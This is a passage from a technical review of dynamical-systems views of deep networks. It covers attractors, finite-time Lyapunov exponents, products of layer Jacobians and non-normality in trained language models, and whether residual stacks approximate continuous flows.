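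Invented layers can also determine whether an attractor exists. The following results hold for any stack of continuous layers and any state z.

| Invented layers | Result |
|---|---|
| Before layer 0, each halves the distance to z | The trajectory that starts from z is the pullback attractor |
| Before layer 0, each doubles the state | No pullback attractor |
| After layer L, each halves the distance to z | Every trajectory is a forward attractor |
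| After layer L, each doubles the state | No forward attractor |

The halving layers in the first row bring any bounded set arbitrarily close to z before the real stack begins, and the real layers then carry z along its trajectory. In the second row, a ball of radius 1 that starts n steps before layer 0 has radius 2^n by layer 0, so no bounded set can attract it. In the last two rows, where the added layers come after layer L, states that differ after layer L either come together or move apart without limit, whatever the real layers did.

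Even repeating the network's own layers gave three different attractors in the example, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on inventing layers unlike the trained ones. The objection that invented layers are unrealistic does have some force when the real stack contracts strongly, because the choice of past then hardly affects the final state. After the 32 alternating layers, the trajectories from 0, 2 and 4/3 are less than a billionth apart. One can measure this contraction using only the real layers, and definitions of finite-time attraction use such measurements in place of the two limits.

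### Could a useful network have a single attractor?

Asking which kinds of attraction could help a network compute also narrows the possibilities. If all states converge on one trajectory, the network loses its input, as Haber and Ruthotto's inward-pulling classifier did. A useful network must keep whatever its output depends on, so attraction can help only if there are several basins, or if states converge in some directions and stay different in others. Each step of this argument needs qualification.

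*Pullback and forward attractors of contractive difference equations* (Huynh and Kalkan, 2022) gives conditions under which trajectories from all starting states converge to a single trajectory. Suppose each map multiplies distances by at most λ_k, and the product of these factors over every block of T consecutive steps is at most some ℓ below 1. With a further condition that keeps states bounded, the system has exactly one bounded entire solution, which is both its pullback and its forward attractor. Individual layers may still expand distances. For example, if the factors alternate between 1.5 and 0.5, each pair of layers multiplies distances by at most 0.75, so the initial differences disappear in the limit.

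After a finite number of layers, however, a difference can be small without being lost. In the example with factors 1.5 and 0.5, up to 1 per cent of an initial difference can remain after 32 layers, and the next step could still depend on it. In exact arithmetic, sixteen layers that halve the distance to 1, followed by sixteen that double it, return every state to where it began. But computers round numbers, which can erase a difference permanently. In bfloat16, a common number format for language models, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart. Two states that began 1 apart would round to the same number well before the sixteenth layer, and no later layer could separate them. The claim therefore requires a rate of convergence and a numerical precision as well as an attractor.

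It also assumes that the input is the starting state. In a recurrent network, the input arrives step by step, and forgetting the starting state can help. Ceni and colleagues discuss the *echo state property*, under which a network driven by a given input sequence forgets its initial state and settles onto a single trajectory. Different input sequences produce different trajectories, so the network can still give different answers. Researchers have long treated this property as a requirement for reliable computation.

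The assumption is correct for the whole residual stream of an ordinary transformer, because the text enters only once, at the start. It can fail for a single token, whose vector can lose all trace of its own starting value and still contain information that attention has brought from other tokens. For example, many vision transformers add an extra token whose final vector is used to classify the image. That token starts from the same vector for every image, so its starting value contains no information about the image. If a measurement follows only one token, convergence that doesn't depend on the token's starting vector is therefore compatible with a useful computation.

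The requirement to preserve whatever the output depends on is better supported. Later states depend only on the current residual stream across all tokens, so if two inputs have identical states at some layer, their later states and outputs are identical too. Inputs that need different outputs must therefore stay distinct at every layer. But the requirement covers only differences that affect the output, and these vary greatly between tasks. A ten-class classifier needs only ten distinguishable final results, whereas a language model gives different next-token probabilities in almost every context.

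A network with several basins can preserve a choice among a limited number of alternatives. Ceni and colleagues give the example of a recurrent network that adds a stream of whole numbers modulo N, returning to 0 after N − 1. The correct answer depends on the starting number, so the same stream must be able to produce N different responses. Ceni and colleagues call the number of simultaneously stable responses to an input the *echo index*, and they argue that a network can compute reliably even when this index is greater than 1.

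A stack may not have several basins even if each of its layers does. Let layer P send all negative numbers to −1 and all others to 3. Let layer Q send all numbers below −2 to −3 and all others to 1. Each layer has two frozen-layer fixed points, each with its own basin. But P only produces −1 or 3, and Q sends both to 1, so P followed by Q sends every input to 1. *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (Ashwin and Ceni, 2023) analyses systems that switch among a finite set of maps, each with its own attractors. Applied to recurrent networks, its results give as many stable responses to a weak input as the network has attractors without input, and only one response to a strong input. For inputs of intermediate strength, the number also depends on how many times in a row each map repeats. An ordinary transformer doesn't repeat its layers, so the basins of its individual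 layers are a poor guide to those of the stack.

Convergence in only some directions better preserves quantities that vary continuously. A layer that maps (x, y) to (x, y/2) pulls states towards the line y = 0, reducing disturbances in y while leaving x unchanged. Sussillo and Barak's recurrent network, which stored two numbers on a plane of slow points, is an example. In a deep stack, the direction that preserves information can change from layer to layer, so it makes more sense to follow differences between inputs through the stack than to look for one fixed line.

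The conclusion is too strong if it says that these are the only possibilities, because a network can have one attracting trajectory, approach it slowly and produce its output while the inputs are still distinguishable. The argument also doesn't establish that a useful network needs attraction. A network that rotates its states preserves all distances between them, and a network that must respond differently to nearly identical inputs may need to expand some distances. The argument does rule out a transformer that gives different answers even though its whole residual stream has become the same for all inputs, to within rounding, before the last layer.

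### When growing length looks like attraction

Measurements of direction can suggest attraction where there is none. Suppose the state entering some layer is (10, 0), and an experimenter adds a perturbation of size 5 at right angles, giving (10, 5). The angle between the two states is about 27 degrees. Suppose the later layers together add (90, 0) to both states, whatever their second coordinate. The states become (100, 0) and (100, 5), and the angle between them falls to about 3 degrees, although the distance between them is still 5.

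The layers in this stack add the same vector with or without the perturbation, so they don't move the perturbed state back toward the original path. The perturbation is still exactly 5, and a larger one would also have kept its full size. On a plot of angle against depth, the perturbed state still seems to return, because cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two vectors align, rises from 0.89 to 0.999.

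To detect a restoring effect, one has to measure the difference between the states before rescaling them. Let δ_l be the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed states entering layer l. Since each layer adds an update to its state,

δ_(l+1) = δ_l + [f_l(h_l + δ_l) − f_l(h_l)]

The term in brackets is the layer's response to the perturbation. In the example it is zero at every layer. If it points against δ_l without overshooting, the layer reduces the difference. Active correction therefore requires this response. One can calculate it by running the model with and without the perturbation and subtracting the updates.

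The same data can separate the two causes of a falling angle. Suppose the length again grows from 10 to 100, but the final angle is only 1 degree. The part of the difference at right angles to the original state has then fallen from 5 to about 1.7. The tangent of the angle has fallen by a factor of about 29. Growth in length accounts for a factor of 10, and the layers' response accounts for the remaining factor of 2.9. If someone perturbs the hidden states of a trained language model and reports only angles, readers can't separate these two factors.

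Growth can still affect what the model does, because the state is rescaled before each layer. A perturbation of size 5 has less influence when the state has length 100 than when it has length 10. This makes the model less sensitive to an early disturbance, but it also weakens everything else the early layers wrote, including information the output needs. An error-correcting mechanism would be more selective. To test for one, an experimenter could apply perturbations of the same size in several directions, some random and others taken from the difference between two real inputs, and measure how much of each remains. If they all shrink by the same proportion, the layers are contracting differences in general, including useful ones. If the random perturbations shrink but the differences between real inputs remain, that is evidence of attraction in only some directions.

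## Measuring stability over a finite number of layers

Experimenters measure stability over a finite time when they perturb the residual stream and follow the difference through the remaining layers. Mathematicians have developed a theory of such measurements, partly to study ocean and atmosphere flows that researchers observe only for a limited period. The theory doesn't require any layers before the first or after the last, but its results depend on choices that wouldn't matter over an infinite time.

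### Attraction on a bounded set of times

In *Linearization of Hyperbolic Finite-Time Processes*, Karrasch (2012) allows any closed and bounded set of times, including a list of separate moments, so the layer numbers 0 to 32 qualify. He assumes that every map is invertible, but a transformer layer need not be.

Lyapunov stability rules out almost nothing over a finite number of layers. A trajectory is stable in this sense if every trajectory that starts close enough to it stays close at all later times. Over infinite time only certain trajectories have this property, but Karrasch points out that nearly all have it over a bounded time. Suppose each of 32 layers multiplies differences by 10. A starting difference of 10⁻⁴⁰ grows only to 10⁻⁸ by the last layer, so the trajectory counts as stable despite the amplification.

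A useful definition has to look at rates instead. For a difference δ between two trajectories, the growth rate between times s and t is

(ln |δ_t| − ln |δ_s|) / (t − s)

A trajectory attracts over a window if this rate is negative for every small difference and every pair of times in the window. In a stack of layers, every layer must therefore shrink every small difference. A trajectory is hyperbolic over the window if the directions around it split into two complementary groups, one in which differences shrink at every step and one in which they grow at every step. Karrasch calls this split an exponential monotonicity dichotomy.

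The choice of window affects which directions count as shrinking. Suppose each layer halves differences in x and doubles differences in y. Over infinitely many layers, only differences with no y-component keep shrinking. Over two layers, the difference (1, 0.1) also shrinks, from length 1.00 to 0.54 and then to 0.47, but a third layer raises its length to 0.81. Over a finite window, the shrinking directions fill a cone around the x-axis, which narrows as the window gets longer.

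The choice of norm, the rule for measuring length, also matters. A layer that maps (x, y) to (x/2 + y, y/2) sends the difference (0, 1) to (1, 0.5). Its ordinary length rises from 1 to 1.12, so the layer fails the test for attraction. If the norm instead counts x at a quarter of its value, the same layer shrinks every difference to at most 64 per cent of its size. Switching between these two norms can change the measured growth by a factor of up to 4. This can alter the rate by up to 0.69 per layer over two layers, but only 0.04 over 32, and the effect tends to zero as the number of layers grows. If the norm could change from layer to layer, its effect on the rate would not be bounded in this way, for the same reason that new coordinates at every layer can turn any state into a fixed point.

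Several classical theorems still hold in finite-time form once the norm and the window are fixed. Karrasch proves that hyperbolicity persists under small changes to the linear maps and gives exact bounds on how large the changes may be. He also proves a finite-time version of the linearised stability theorem, which lets one infer attraction near a trajectory from the linearised maps alone. The classical stable manifold theorem, which extends the shrinking directions into curved surfaces, also has a finite-time version. None of these results identifies a limit that the states approach, because the window is finite.

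### Growth across the whole stack

The most common finite-time measure compares only the start and the end of the window. A small perturbation δ_0 of the first state becomes, to a good approximation,

δ_L = J_(L−1) … J_1 J_0 δ_0

after L layers, where J_l is the Jacobian of layer l at the state that enters it. The product of Jacobians turns a small sphere of perturbations into an ellipsoid. The singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … of the product are the lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes relative to the sphere's radius. The *finite-time Lyapunov exponents* are

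λ_i = (1/L) ln σ_i

An exponent of 0.1 over 32 layers means growth by a factor of about 25, and an exponent of 0 means no net change in size. Karrasch notes that his theory yields exactly these exponents if the set of times contains only two moments, so they don't measure what happens between them. For example, every exponent is 0 in the earlier stack of sixteen halving and sixteen doubling layers, although the two halves have exponents of −0.69 and 0.69.

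The starting perturbations are also a choice. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) explain in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* that this choice matters little over infinite time but can change the result considerably over a short window. As a first benchmark, researchers usually take a sphere of perturbations, equal in size in every direction. Differences between real texts may not be spread so evenly, so the direction with the largest exponent may be one in which real inputs hardly differ.

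Computing the product is more work than inspecting each layer's eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues can give the wrong answer. Let two layers have the Jacobians

A = [0 2; 0 0] and B = [0 0; 2 0]

where a semicolon separates the rows. A takes (x, y) to (2y, 0), and B takes (x, y) to (0, 2x). All eigenvalues of both matrices are 0, so by the usual test for fixed points each layer looks as stable as possible. Indeed, applying A twice sends everything to 0. But A followed by B takes (0, y) to (2y, 0) and then to (0, 4y). The product multiplies one direction by 4, which gives a largest exponent of 0.69. Replacing the zeros on the diagonals with 0.1, so that both matrices are invertible, leaves the growth slightly above 4.

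This is because an eigenvalue describes what happens when a matrix acts again on its own output, which no layer of a standard transformer does. Eigenvalues can also wrongly suggest that differences will grow. If one layer doubles x and quarters y, and the next quarters x and doubles y, each has an eigenvalue of 2, but together they halve every difference.

Singular values of separate layers are a safer guide, but they give only an upper bound, since the largest singular value of a product is at most the product of the layers' largest singular values. The two are equal if each layer maps its most stretched direction onto the direction that the next layer stretches most, as happens with A and B.

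Eigenvalues are reliable in the special case where every layer's Jacobian is *normal*, meaning that it commutes with its transpose. The singular values of a normal matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so if every layer's eigenvalues also lie inside the unit circle, the whole stack must shrink every small difference. A and B are far from normal, and so are many layers of trained language models.

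### Ridges at decision boundaries

The exponents depend on the starting state, so one can map them across the inputs of a classifier. Suppose a classifier has four layers that each send x to tanh(2x), and the sign of the result determines the class. At 0, the boundary between the classes, each layer doubles small differences, so the four layers multiply them by 16 and the exponent is 0.69. Around an input of 0.5, the four layers shrink small differences to about 1 per cent of their original size, because tanh flattens out as its input grows, and the exponent is about −1.15. With two-dimensional inputs, the high values would form a ridge along the boundary.

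Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, looked for such ridges in small fully connected networks. The networks first learned to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. They trained on 40,000 points and classified at least 98 per cent correctly. In narrow, deep networks, a ridge of large exponents followed the circle, and the direction of greatest stretching was at right angles to it. Adding layers sharpened the ridge, but the total growth on it levelled off. Storm and colleagues attribute the levelling off to training, since the network only needs to turn the typical gap between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary into an output difference of about 1.

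The ridges faded as the networks became wider, because the largest singular value approached the same limit for every input. Storm and colleagues suggest that a wide network instead separates the classes by mapping the inputs into a space with so many dimensions that the last layer can divide them. To support this, they trained only the output weights of two-layer networks and left the hidden weights random. The error fell as the width increased, though fully trained networks still made fewer mistakes.

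On images of handwritten digits, a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons had low or negative exponents at the centre of each digit's cluster and larger ones between clusters. Test images with larger exponents were more often misclassified. When Storm and colleagues gradually altered a 9 until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary between the two classes and fell again on the other side.

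They describe the two sides of the circle as "basins of attraction". The measurements show that small differences grow across the boundary, while elsewhere they grow less or shrink. The measurements do not require further layers in which the two groups would converge to separate attractors.

Kuehn and Wöhrer find similar ridges in neural differential equations that classify points in a plane. They connect the ridges to *coherent sets*, which come from fluid dynamics and could serve as a finite-time substitute for basins. A region at the start is coherent with a region at the end if the flow carries nearly all of the first region's volume into the second. The second region has to be chosen independently, because every region is perfectly coherent with its own image. In a classifier, it can be the set of outputs assigned to a class. Ridges of large exponents are easier to compute than coherent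 sets, but Kuehn and Wöhrer caution that the two are linked in many situations but not all.

A decision boundary does not require a ridge. If each of the four toy layers doubled x, the sign of the result would give the same classes, but the exponent would be 0.69 everywhere. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) prove in *Dynamics to decision* that trained classifiers can differ in this way, and that whether a ridge appears depends on where in the network one measures the exponent.

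They begin with two equally common classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds of the same width. Let r be an input's signed distance from the boundary, and let α be the distance between the cloud centres divided by the variance. The best possible classifier assigns the second class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−αr)). The slope of this function is

(α/4) sech²(αr/2)

which is largest at r = 0 and falls off on both sides. At the level of output probabilities, the ridge therefore lies exactly on the boundary.

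That can fail with three classes whose centres are equally far apart. On the boundary between two classes, those two each have probability a and the third has 1 − 2a. Panahi and colleagues prove that the exponent has a maximum across the boundary if a is above about 0.379. It has a minimum if a is between 1/3 and about 0.379, which is near the point where all three classes meet. The direction of greatest stretching is still perpendicular to the boundary in both cases. A small trained network reproduced the maximum and the minimum.

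One step earlier in the network is the logit, the number that the last step converts into a probability. Here the result depends on the loss function, which measures the error that training tries to reduce. For the two Gaussian classes, the ideal logits are

- squared error with targets −1 and 1: tanh(αr/2)
- cross-entropy: αr

Both change sign at r = 0, so they produce the same classifications. The first is steepest at the boundary and produces a ridge, while the second has slope α everywhere and produces none. Storm and colleagues trained their networks on the circle with squared error, whereas language models normally use cross-entropy, so the same ridges may not appear in language models.

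Hidden layers allow still more freedom, because the output may not depend on everything they contain. In one example from Panahi and colleagues, the hidden state is (tanh x, tanh(2(x − 1))) and the output depends only on the first number. The boundary is at x = 0, where the hidden state stretches small differences in x by a factor of 1.01. At x = 1 the factor is 2.04, but almost all of that stretching is in the second number, which doesn't affect the output.

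Panahi and colleagues also changed the hidden exponents of a trained network without changing its decisions much. They continued training one copy as usual and another with penalties for stretching away from the boundary or in directions the output ignores. Under ordinary training, 19.2 per cent of 4,813 test points had more hidden stretching than the nearest point on the boundary. With the penalties, the share was 0.12 per cent, at nearly the same accuracy. The pattern of exponents in hidden layers is thus partly independent of what the network decides. Exponents measured in a transformer's residual stream are hidden-layer exponents, so a ridge in them is not enough to identify a decision boundary.

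### Perturbations in trained language models

Fernando and Guitchounts measured Jacobians in three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of each of 1,000 passages. They passed that token's vector through each layer separately, without the other tokens of the passage. These derivatives are exact for the isolated layer, but they omit how attention to earlier tokens would respond to a perturbation, so they are not the derivatives of the model as it reads the passage.

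For the product of all layers, Fernando and Guitchounts report the *effective rank*,

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), with p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. The effective rank was 6.7 for the 32 layers of Llama, whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and 5.9 for the 42 layers of Gemma. In OLMo it fell from about 326 at random initialisation to about 42 after training, so most of the concentration comes from training. This is a fall by a factor of about 8, though Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as two orders of magnitude. Their calculation kept at most 512 directions of the product, so it may have underestimated the value at initialisation and therefore the size of the fall.

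They interpret the Llama result as meaning that only about seven input directions survive to the last layer, but the effective rank doesn't establish this. Suppose a stack multiplies one direction by 100 and leaves 99 others at their original size. Its effective rank is about 1.1, although all 100 directions survive. A low effective rank shows that perturbations grow very unequally, but one needs the singular values to tell whether the weaker directions shrink or just grow less.

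Fernando and Guitchounts also tested how much of this concentration depends on non-normality. They averaged each layer's Jacobian over the passages and wrote the average as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

Here Q is a change to another set of perpendicular axes, Λ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues, and N has nonzero entries only above the diagonal. N is zero exactly when J is normal, so scaling N changes the non-normality without changing the eigenvalues. Scaling N strongly affected the effective rank of the full product.

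| Model | N removed | As trained | N doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

The trained values for Llama and OLMo differ somewhat from the earlier ones, perhaps because this calculation builds up the truncated product differently. In untrained OLMo, scaling N had almost no effect. The amount of non-normality alone did not explain the result. When Fernando and Guitchounts replaced N with random matrices of the same overall size, the effective rank rose to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo.

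The experiment shows the same effect in large models as the example of A and B does in two dimensions. Each layer kept its eigenvalues, but the behaviour of the stack changed about sixfold. Scaling up N also increased the size of the product by several orders of magnitude, which suggests that the low effective rank comes at least partly from strong amplification of a few directions. However, the test altered a linear approximation built from averaged Jacobians, so it doesn't show how the language models themselves would perform without non-normality.

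### Complex eigenvalues and rotation

About 98 per cent of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians are complex. Each complex pair corresponds to a plane in which applying the matrix repeatedly produces a spiral. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that transformers carry information through rotating patterns at every depth.

A large random matrix would have nearly the same percentage of complex eigenvalues, so the observed percentage is not evidence of a learned rotation. By a standard result in random-matrix theory, an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues on average. For n = 4,096, as in Llama and OLMo, that is about 51, which leaves 98.8 per cent complex. For Gemma's 2,560 coordinates, the figure is 98.4 per cent. The skip connection doesn't affect this comparison, because it adds 1 to every eigenvalue and doesn't change the imaginary parts.

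The percentage also doesn't measure how large the rotations are. Fernando and Guitchounts count an eigenvalue as complex if its imaginary part exceeds one millionth, so 1 + 0.00001i counts even though it corresponds to a rotation of less than a thousandth of a degree.

Even a large angle in one layer would not by itself show rotation through depth, because each layer acts only once and the next has its own planes and angles. Two successive layers could turn a difference in opposite directions or in unrelated planes. Evidence of rotation through depth would require tracking actual differences, or products of Jacobians, over several layers.

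Fernando and Guitchounts also describe Llama's early layers as nearly pure rotators, because the directions these layers stretch most barely overlap with the directions of the stretched output. But low overlap doesn't imply that a matrix is close to a rotation. Matrix A has no overlap, since it takes the second axis to the first, yet its eigenvalues are real and it sends one direction to zero. A pure rotation is a normal matrix and keeps every length, whereas Llama's early layers are strongly non-normal and stretch some directions about a million times as much as others.

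Comparing trained models with untrained ones gives firmer results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between input and output directions in OLMo's middle layers is 0.95 before training and 0.65 after. In the late layers, it falls only from 0.98 to 0.86. Llama's late layers also look fairly symmetric, but mostly because of the skip connection. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtract the skip connection's identity matrix, the overlap stays below about 0.2 at every depth.

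### Expanding layers in Pythia

Farid measured the growth of small perturbations in two small language models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12, at public checkpoints from initialisation to the end of training. He treated each layer as a map on the residual stream of all 16 tokens in a text, so his Jacobians include attention between tokens. For each layer, he computed the largest singular value and subtracted the growth in the length of the residual stream to get an exponent for expansion relative to the size of the state. He also computed an exponent for the whole stack, without that correction.

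A third quantity, which he calls κ, is the logarithm of the stack's largest singular value divided by the sum of the logarithms of the separate layers' largest singular values. A value of 1, as for A and B, means that each layer maps the direction it expands most onto the direction the next layer expands most.

| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
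|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent of single layers, relative to the state's growth | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| κ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Training made individual layers far more expansive but changed the stack as a whole much less. In trained Pythia-70M, the most expanded perturbation grows by a factor of roughly 700 over six layers. If each layer's most expanded output lined up with the direction the next layer expands most, the factor would be on the order of a hundred million. Multiplying the layers' individual growth factors would therefore greatly exaggerate the model's sensitivity.

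It is unclear how general the falling alignment is. In OLMo, Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. The overlap was at chance level before training and about twice that afterwards, so it rose, whereas Farid's κ fell. The studies differ in model, number of directions and whether they include other tokens, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Farid's figures are also averages over only eight prompts.

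### Conclusions that need no attractor

Let σ_1 be the largest singular value of the product of the layer Jacobians along a trajectory. A sufficiently small perturbation of size ε then changes the final state by at most about σ_1·ε. If σ_1 is below 1, the stack brings all sufficiently close neighbours of that trajectory closer together, whatever a further layer would do. Farid's exponents for the whole stack are positive on average, so the Pythia models do not bring all close neighbours together when differences are measured in ordinary length. Because he doesn't correct these exponents for growth in the residual stream, the perturbations might still shrink relative to the state.

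For states that are further apart, the exponents at the two states aren't enough to tell whether they come closer. In the stack of four tanh layers, the exponents at 0.5 and −0.5 are both about −1.15, yet these inputs start 1 apart and end about 1.9 apart, because the region of strong growth around 0 lies between them. To guarantee that two states come closer, one has to show that σ_1 is below 1 at every point on the line between them. An experimenter who computes Jacobians only along the paths of real texts hasn't tested this condition, which covers a whole region of states.

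## Whether a stack of layers approximates a continuous flow

Many researchers defend dynamical language for transformers by arguing that a deep residual network approximates a differential equation. A good approximation would give guarantees about states at any distance from each other, which Jacobians measured along a few paths cannot. The approximation is good only if the layers' updates are small, and some of its benefits also require neighbouring layers to be similar.

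### What a flow would add

Let the state follow the equation

dx/ds = v(x, s)

where s is a continuous depth that runs from 0 to 1 and v is the velocity. Suppose that v is Lipschitz in x, meaning that the velocities of two states at the same depth differ by at most a fixed multiple L of the distance between them. Then exactly one path passes through each state at each depth. Paths from two different inputs therefore never meet at the same depth, and one can run the equation backwards from any output to recover its input. *Learning to Integrate* (2025) calls the map from inputs to later states the flow map and describes it as continuous and invertible. If v also changes smoothly with s, the state's velocity does too.

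Strictly, mathematicians use "flow" for systems whose velocity doesn't depend on depth s, but the literature on neural networks also uses it when the velocity does depend on s. In that case, two paths can pass through the same state at different depths and then separate. Even at the same depth, two paths can have the same vector for a single token, because their vectors for the other tokens may differ.

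The paths of a flow never meet, so on a line they keep their order. A residual layer with the update −3x/2 takes x to −x/2. This map is invertible but reverses the order of all numbers, so no flow on the line can produce it. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) compares two trained residual networks with 300 layers. One learned the function x²/2, and its paths were smooth and did not cross. The other learned −x²/2, which reverses the order of positive inputs, and its paths crossed.

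An extra dimension removes this obstacle. Rotating a plane by half a turn takes (x, 0) to (−x, 0) without any two paths meeting. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so the rule that paths cannot cross mainly prevents a network from merging two states exactly.

### Layers as Euler steps

Euler's method solves a differential equation approximately by holding the velocity constant over each short step. With N steps between depth 0 and depth 1, it computes

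x(n+1) = x(n) + (1/N) v(x(n), n/N)

This is a residual layer whose update is multiplied by 1/N. For the earlier toy layer, the flow starting from 0 reached 0.787. One step gives 1, two give 0.875, four give 0.828 and 32 give 0.792. Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error.

An ordinary transformer does not scale its updates by 1/N, where N is the number of layers. For a single model this makes no formal difference, because multiplying every update by N and then dividing by N leaves it unchanged. The factor matters when researchers compare networks of different depths, because it makes each update smaller as N grows. A single trained model has a fixed depth, so it does not approach a limit as depth grows. Saying that it approximates a flow therefore has to mean that its states lie close to the solution of a particular equation.

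Sander and colleagues bound that distance. They choose a velocity that equals the layers' updates, without the factor 1/N, at the depths 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on, and varies smoothly in between. The network's state x_n then satisfies

|x_n − x(n/N)| ≤ C_N (e^L − 1) / (2LN)

where C_N is the largest value of |∂v/∂s + (∂v/∂x)v|. This quantity is the acceleration along a path. Its second term comes from the movement of the state, and its first from the change in the layers. If the updates of two neighbouring layers differ by δ at the same state, the interpolated velocity has to change by δ over a depth of only 1/N, which makes the first term about Nδ. The N cancels in the bound, so the error is certain to vanish with depth only if δ shrinks as well. Sander and colleagues also show that one cannot improve the bound in general, because the velocity as + b produces an error of exactly |a|/(2N).

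The factor containing L can make the bound useless. It is about 0.86 for L = 1 but about 1,100 for L = 10. In Farid's trained Pythia-70M, the layers expand their most sensitive directions about twentyfold on average, which puts L above 100. The bound then permits almost any error, so one would have to measure the actual error, which could still be small.

### Filling in between the layers

In an example from Sander and colleagues, a network and its differential equation give different outputs at every depth. Each of the network's N layers adds θ²/N to the state, where θ is the layer's weight, and the weights alternate between 1 and −1. Since θ² is always 1, a network that starts at 0 outputs 1. The differential equation also needs weights between the layers. If these run in a straight line from 1 to −1 and back, they pass through 0 each time, and θ² averages 1/3. The equation therefore outputs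 1/3, however many layers there are.

This disagreement depends on how one fills the gaps between layers. Interpolating the updates instead of the weights gives 1, because neighbouring updates are equal. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) uses a third method, holding each layer's weights constant until the next layer begins, which also gives 1.

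If the weights are held constant within each step, the rule doesn't depend on s during that step, so the error comes only from the movement of the state. The error is then at most proportional to 1/N, even if neighbouring layers are completely different, provided the updates are bounded and Lipschitz with constants that don't grow with N. But the velocity can jump at every layer, and adding layers produces a new equation instead of a better approximation to the old one. Small updates alone can therefore be enough to prevent trajectories from crossing, but smooth change with depth also requires neighbouring layers to be similar.

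If each update is small, a network can be run approximately backwards. Sander and colleagues tested this by subtracting an update computed at the later state to recover each earlier state, and used the results to train the network with less memory. The method failed on a stage of 23 blocks in ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, during training on ImageNet photographs. It worked on a network with 100 blocks per stage, which they had made by training 8 blocks per stage with shared weights, copying those weights into the deeper network and then training every block separately, which raised accuracy from 73.1 to 75.1 per cent. Networks of ordinary depth may therefore take steps that are too large to approximate a continuous flow, although it is possible to build accurate networks that take small ones.

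They also prove that training can keep neighbouring layers similar. Their theorem covers linear layers, which take x to x + θ_n x/N. It assumes that the initial loss and weights are small and that neighbouring weights initially differ by at most a constant times 1/N. Gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, then keeps these differences of order 1/N throughout training, because neighbouring layers with similar weights and states also have similar gradients, so they change in similar ways. If the initial weights approach a smooth function of depth as N grows, the trained weights do too, and the network approaches a differential equation at rate 1/N.

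Standard initialisation doesn't meet these assumptions because it draws each layer's weights independently. The theorem shows that training can preserve smoothness in linear networks, but not that training creates it in a transformer.

### When the limit is random

If layers start with independent random weights, a step size of 1/√L, rather than 1/L, gives a meaningful limit as the number of layers L grows. With 100 layers and steps of 1/100, the state moves a distance of 1 if all the steps point the same way, but only about 0.1 if their directions are independent, because the steps partly cancel. This smaller distance tends to 0 as layers are added. With steps of 1/√100, steps in independent directions add up to about 1, while aligned steps add up to 10.

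*Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two limits for a network with L layers. Updates scaled by 1/L lead to an ordinary differential equation if the weights are nearly constant from layer to layer. Updates scaled by 1/√L, with independent random weights, lead to a stochastic differential equation, in which a random force pushes the state at every moment. The resulting paths are continuous but have no velocity, because the state moves by about √Δ over a short depth interval Δ, and the ratio √Δ/Δ grows without limit as Δ shrinks.

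Fedorov and colleagues prove this second limit for a simplified transformer with attention but no MLPs. Its query and key matrices stay fixed, its value matrices (which transform the vectors that attention averages) are random, and it rescales every token to unit length after each layer. Each layer applies the same random matrix to all tokens, so once the weights are drawn, all inputs follow the same rule. By the standard theory of such equations, paths of the full state still don't cross.

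Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, draw independent weights for every head in every layer and find that the limit can be deterministic or stochastic, depending on how depth, step size and the number of heads grow together. Both works describe networks at initialisation, but Fedorov and colleagues cite experiments that suggest training adds a deterministic part with strong correlations between successive layers.

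### Step sizes in trained language models

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how much each layer of a trained language model changes a token's vector. In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the vector by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by a fairly even amount, roughly 26 degrees. This pattern held for 99.6 per cent of tokens. The remaining tokens' vectors stopped changing early, and the ones Liu and colleagues checked belonged to the first tokens of documents. Vector length changed little in the middle layers, so growing vectors don't explain the small angles there.

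Across Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers fell roughly in proportion to 1/L, as in the scaling that leads to an ordinary differential equation. The deeper Pythia models are mostly wider too, so it is hard to attribute the fall to depth alone. Neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, which Liu and colleagues regard as inconsistent with smooth dynamics. They propose that many layers instead compute similar approximations of the same transformation, with individual errors that partly cancel.

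A network's path can be smooth on a coarser scale even if neighbouring updates are only weakly correlated. Suppose every update is the sum of a common vector m and an independent random error three times as long. Neighbouring updates then have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. Over L layers, the common parts add up to L times m, while the errors add up to a vector about 3√L times as long as m. The accumulated error is 61 per cent of the common movement after 24 layers and 10 per cent after 900. A smooth curve would therefore describe the 900-layer network well and the 24-layer network poorly, although neighbouring updates are equally similar in both. A better test would add up the updates in blocks of several layers and compare neighbouring blocks. In this example, neighbouring blocks of eight layers have a similarity of 0.47.

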